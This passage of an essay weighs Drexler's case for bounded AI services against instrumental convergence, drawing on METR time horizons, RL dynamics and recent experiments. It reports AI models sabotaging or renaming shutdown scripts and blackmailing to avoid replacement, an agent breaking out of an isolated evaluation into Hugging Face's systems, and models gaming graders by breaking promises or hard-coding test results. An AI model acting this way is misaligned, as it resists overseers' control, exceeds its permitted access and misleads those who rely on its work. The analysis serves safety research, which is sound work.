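METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how much work a single system can do without dividing it up. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers mainly software tasks, GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR added GPT-5 in August 2025, and by May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added tasks that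 take people far longer, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Before the update, the length of tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling about every four months.

The trend is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

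These results are relevant to the dispute about division because of how METR defines a task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has been tried. Longer horizons therefore mean single systems are taking over more of the work that is hard to split, much as Shah expected.

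These tasks are still bounded in Drexler's sense. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR limits the time an agent may take and the amount of text it may process. This fits Shah's definition of a service. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 16 hours might take an agent only a few. A month-long task could also be bounded, as long as it had limits.

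Longer tasks weaken the protection the limits provide. They give a service more time to benefit from extra computing power or access before its deadline. They also reduce the number of handoffs between services, where somebody can check the work. If the hearing-aid firm divides 160 hours of research, roughly a working month, into one-hour jobs, it has 159 handoffs, compared with nine for 16-hour jobs.

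Running the firm differs from METR's longest tasks because nobody can quickly check whether a strategy is right. METR also tested models on work that requires more judgement, including designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

Reports from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also suggest that AI research still needs people to direct it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described systems that could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That rate is modest compared with what OpenAI described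 in September, probably in part because everyday research is often less well defined. Ngo's chief executive becomes unnecessary only when a person can no longer improve on the AI's advice, and in AI research, at least, people still seemed able to improve on it in late 2026.

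## Language-model agents given limited tasks

Developers can write down a bounded task for an AI system, but not the system's goals. A language model acquires whatever goals it has in training. It first learns to predict text, mostly by human authors. Most developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader, often an automatic program, scores the model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Drexler's argument depends on this process producing systems that care only about finishing the current job. The orthogonality thesis allows such systems, but it also allows systems that do the same job well while wanting something else, and it gives no reason to expect one kind rather than the other.

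### The objection from training

Yudkowsky and Soares expect systems that want something else. In *Instrumental Convergence*, they imagine a superintelligent machine that cares about a hundred to ten million strange things. They argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that such a machine would probably never have enough. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people on land don't hoard oxygen, because their desire for it is easy to satisfy. A desire to make the world better has no such limit, so someone with both desires can always use more resources. One insatiable preference is therefore enough to make the whole set insatiable.

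The more preferences a system has, the more likely it is that at least one is insatiable. If training gives a system 100 preferences, each with an independent 1% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one insatiable preference is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An insatiable preference can still have a deadline. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible by Friday has no use for a galaxy that it would take a million years to reach. An insatiable preference can also be weak, and a stronger preference for leaving people alone could outweigh it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the system would need some reason to leave people the resources they use, and they doubt that training would supply one.

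Critics have also found a probability mistake in arguments of this kind. One of them calls it "diagnostic dilution", which means replacing a specific fact with a vaguer one that follows from it. Somebody guessing how many children a new acquaintance has would make this mistake by considering only that the answer is a whole number that fits into 32 bits of computer memory. Almost all such numbers are above a million, but a guess of a million children would be absurd. The critic's example for AI is a system that builds football stadiums. It has to make plans and overcome obstacles, so it is a goal-directed agent. Even if 99% of all possible goal-directed agents would eliminate anyone who threatened their plans, the systems that build stadiums could all be in the other 1%.

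Defenders of the objection answer that systems that complete long tasks are typical goal-directed agents, because they have to keep returning to some target despite obstacles, and that target may differ from the one developers intended. But if the target is whatever the prompt asks for, people can change it by changing the prompt. Experiments on real models can provide some evidence about where a trained model's target comes from, which reasoning about all possible agents cannot do.

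### Shutdown during a task and after it

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models a short series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, and sometimes did so even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The model resisted being turned off even though its task was clearly bounded.

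Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models could not tell which instruction took priority. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. In the versions with a shutdown during the task, they counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem.

| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown during the task, with no advance instruction | 7% |
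| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the first version look worse than it was, because the other runs included harmless responses such as submitting answers early. But in some runs of the second version, the model tried to rename or disable the shutdown script. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

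The last row comes close to the test that the translation example could not provide. During the task, even an agent with a bounded goal has reason to resist shutdown, because staying on helps it finish. After submitting its answers, it gains nothing more by staying on, but an agent with goals beyond the maths problems would still have reason to resist. All three models accepted shutdown at that point. This result fits Drexler's delay argument, although a model that only follows clear instructions would behave the same way.

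The DeepMind researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. Other researchers objected that this was still instrumental convergence, since the models resisted because shutdown would have stopped them from finishing the task. Both explanations can be right, since the instructions allowed the models to put the task first, which gave them a reason to avoid shutdown. Clarifying the instructions changed what the models were trying to achieve, so the drop in resistance does not rule out instrumental convergence. Palisade's own clarified instructions reduced the resistance without eliminating it. A better test would give a model its goal through training instead of a prompt, then check whether a clear instruction to shut down overrides that goal.

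The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the first version, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 89% of the noncompliant runs with the second version, though there were far fewer of them.

### Behaviour learned from people

Imitation is another possible explanation. In his 2023 update, Drexler wrote that language models add "a strange twist" to Section 19. They show that intelligence can emerge without goals, but depending on the prompt, they can also play the role of a system that pursues a bounded goal or one that plans to conquer the world. He added that a model playing such a role in effect becomes that system. He found this far from reassuring, because a model could attempt the worst behaviour of an imagined agent even without a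 rational reason to.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that imitation and convergence are hard to tell apart. Researchers told models in a fictional company that a newer system was about to replace them. Most of the models resorted to blackmail to prevent this, even when they had no assigned goal and the new system had the same goals as they did. A successor with the same goals would carry on the work, which removes the usual instrumental reason for self-preservation. Some models reasoned that they could not verify the successor's goals, which is the kind of reason Bostrom's thesis predicts. Others asserted without further argument that self-preservation was critical, which looks more like imitation of fiction. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

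Later tests produced a similar contrast. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, and that businesses hardly ever write such prompts. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models protected other models from shutdown even without such language. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a history of friendly interaction with. According to a later Fortune article, the researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

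Imitation explains this better than convergence does, because keeping another model running has no obvious value for the task. Researchers could test this by separately varying how friendly the other model had been and how useful it was to the task. If only friendliness made a difference, that would favour imitation, while an effect of usefulness would suggest that the model was protecting a resource. Finding that the behaviour was imitation would help developers decide what to change in training, but a disabled shutdown mechanism would be just as dangerous.

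### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI got out of a cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced some usual restrictions to see what the models behind the agent could do. Brinsa adds that the models had not spontaneously developed a political agenda.

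The agent gained access to systems outside its task, as the convergence thesis would predict if the access helped with the task. The agent would not have needed a goal that extended beyond the evaluation, since such access can be useful before the deadline. But the break-in alone does not show why the agent did it, and a model imitating hackers described in its training text might have done the same.

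The task may also have been badly specified. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability, and OpenAI had loosened its restrictions, so Drexler could fairly say the case is a poor guide to services with proper limits. But OpenAI had intended the evaluation to be isolated, and a limit protects people only if developers can enforce it. To tell the explanations apart, evaluators could repeat the test with an explicit rule against leaving the test environment. If the break-ins stopped, the original instructions were probably at fault. If they continued, evaluators could make outside systems useless for the task. An agent that had broken in only to complete the task would then have no reason to do so, but one that was imitating hackers might still break in.

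### Pleasing the grader

A system that seeks a high score may look exactly like one that aims to do the job, because graders usually reward doing the job. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers took versions of o3 from different points in an RL run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt, or recognise them as a test.

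Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model ignored what it believed the grader rewarded, that belief would not make it break the promise more often. In the early version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. In the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, and the models' written reasoning often made the choice explicit. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also increasingly favored the grader's preferences over those of users or developers on matters such as which kind of quotation marks to use.

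Ambiguous instructions do not explain this result well, because the documents stated what each side wanted. Imitation probably does not explain all of it either, because the two copies differed only in their documents and the effect grew during RL. Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives everyday examples of the same tendency, such as models that write the expected test results directly into a program, but describes the misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent.

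In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and not finding the effect. The o3 versions had also received no safety training, so the 87% does not estimate how often a released product would break a promise.

These results count against Drexler's claim, in his 2023 update, that language models do not seek reward. He described reward as a mechanism for adjusting a model's parameters. This is a good account of what reward does in training, but a model can learn about the mechanism and begin to act on what it has learned.

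Højmark and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might seek reward. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Seeking approval would be a convergent subgoal only in the second case, and their experiment cannot show which case applies. Researchers could test this by observing what a model does when it believes that graders can no longer affect anything it cares about. A model that sought approval only as protection would then have no reason to keep seeking it.

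### How many small tasks could teach one general aim

Drexler's picture of development relies on training systems for particular jobs. But a general-purpose language model is trained on many jobs, and it may learn something different from them together than it would from any one alone. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations introduce a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that one such trait, reward-seeking, is more likely to emerge the more varied the training is.

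Training on more kinds of task can favor reward-seeking over tricks that each work on only one kind. Suppose a given amount of training would strengthen a trick by 5 units if all of it went to that trick's kind of task, and would strengthen reward-seeking by 1 unit whatever the tasks were. With one kind of task, the trick gains five times as much as reward-seeking. With ten kinds sharing the training equally, each trick gains 0.5 units, while reward-seeking still gains 1. This assumes that reward-seeking carries over perfectly between kinds of task and that the tricks do not carry over at all.

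*Physics of RL* describes the process more fully with a toy model. If *p* is the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about reward, *S* the average score of such attempts and *L* the average score of the others, the expected score is *pS* + (1 − *p*)*L*. When *S* is greater than *L*, training tends to increase *p*. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be for it to become dominant. It may never become dominant if ordinary skills improve quickly enough or carry over well between tasks.

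Work on trained models supports the general mechanism. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates how fast a behaviour grows by multiplying how common it already is by its average advantage in score, so a behaviour in 1% of attempts initially grows a fiftieth as fast as an equally advantageous one in 50%. Together, the two quantities predicted changes during RL better than initial frequency alone. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked three internal features of a model as it trained on school maths problems, and found that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether training strengthened or weakened it. Even training on small, bounded problems can therefore change a model in ways nobody specified, though neither result shows that it creates an ambition to seize power.

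This weakens Drexler's inference from bounded tasks to bounded goals. In 2023, he argued that extensive RL had become less worrying because language models could acquire broad knowledge without it, and that learning focused on particular tasks seemed less hazardous. Developers have since greatly expanded their use of RL. Giving every task a strict deadline would not remove the pressure towards reward-seeking, because all the tasks have reward in common.

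Reward-seeking could still be a bounded goal. A model that cares only about its score on the current task gains nothing from resources that arrive after the task ends, though it might tamper with the grader before then. A model that wants high scores indefinitely has an unbounded goal and a reason to avoid shutdown. Drexler points out that rewards in training do not add up to something a system must want more of, and that a system trained to win a game need not want to play often, or at all. But the bounded and unbounded models could behave identically on every training task. If so, training would not favour the bounded one. Researchers could look for the difference by offering a model a lower score now in exchange for control over how graders score it later.

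Varied training can also help good behaviour generalise. OpenAI researchers used RL to train models in truthfulness, fairness and other beneficial traits across several fields. On more than 80% of over 50 tests, these models outperformed models trained with the same amount of computation. This is encouraging, but a model that learned to please graders might also do well on many of these tests.

### Whether one safe design is enough

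In January 2026, Drexler substantially revised his 2025 essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In it, he accepts that arguments for instrumental convergence are "correct given their conditions". The main condition is that a system acts on final goals and does not just reason about them. He argues that current methods do not create a basic drive to survive, because training does not score a model on its own survival. Survival-seeking can still come from human text, reinforcement learning or a design that maintains persistent goals. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers can address it because it depends on their choices.

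Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, so his main worry is systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media feeds do when they maximise engagement. The o3 results fit this account better than they fit a survival drive, except that the late version of o3 had learned to put satisfying its grader ahead of serving the people it worked for. A contingent tendency can still be common. If varied RL encourages reward-seeking, the tendency depends on a choice that most leading developers have already made.

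Drexler also claims that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof. He says they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he only has to show that some designs remain bounded and steerable. The logic is sound, since one counterexample refutes a universal claim. The argument works well against anyone who infers a drive for power from intelligence alone, which was the target of Section 19.

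Yudkowsky and Soares write only that the convergent subgoals are useful for "almost any goal", and they grant that a superhuman AI that cares deeply about people is possible. Their claim is a forecast about what developers will get if they race ahead with current methods. That forecast needs evidence too, and the models that accepted shutdown after finishing their maths problems do not support it. But the existence of a safe design does not refute it. To do that, Drexler would have to show that developers will choose designs of the kind he describes, even if Ngo is right that such designs struggle to compete with unified agents. In 2023, Drexler himself forecast that people would probably build general agents anyway.
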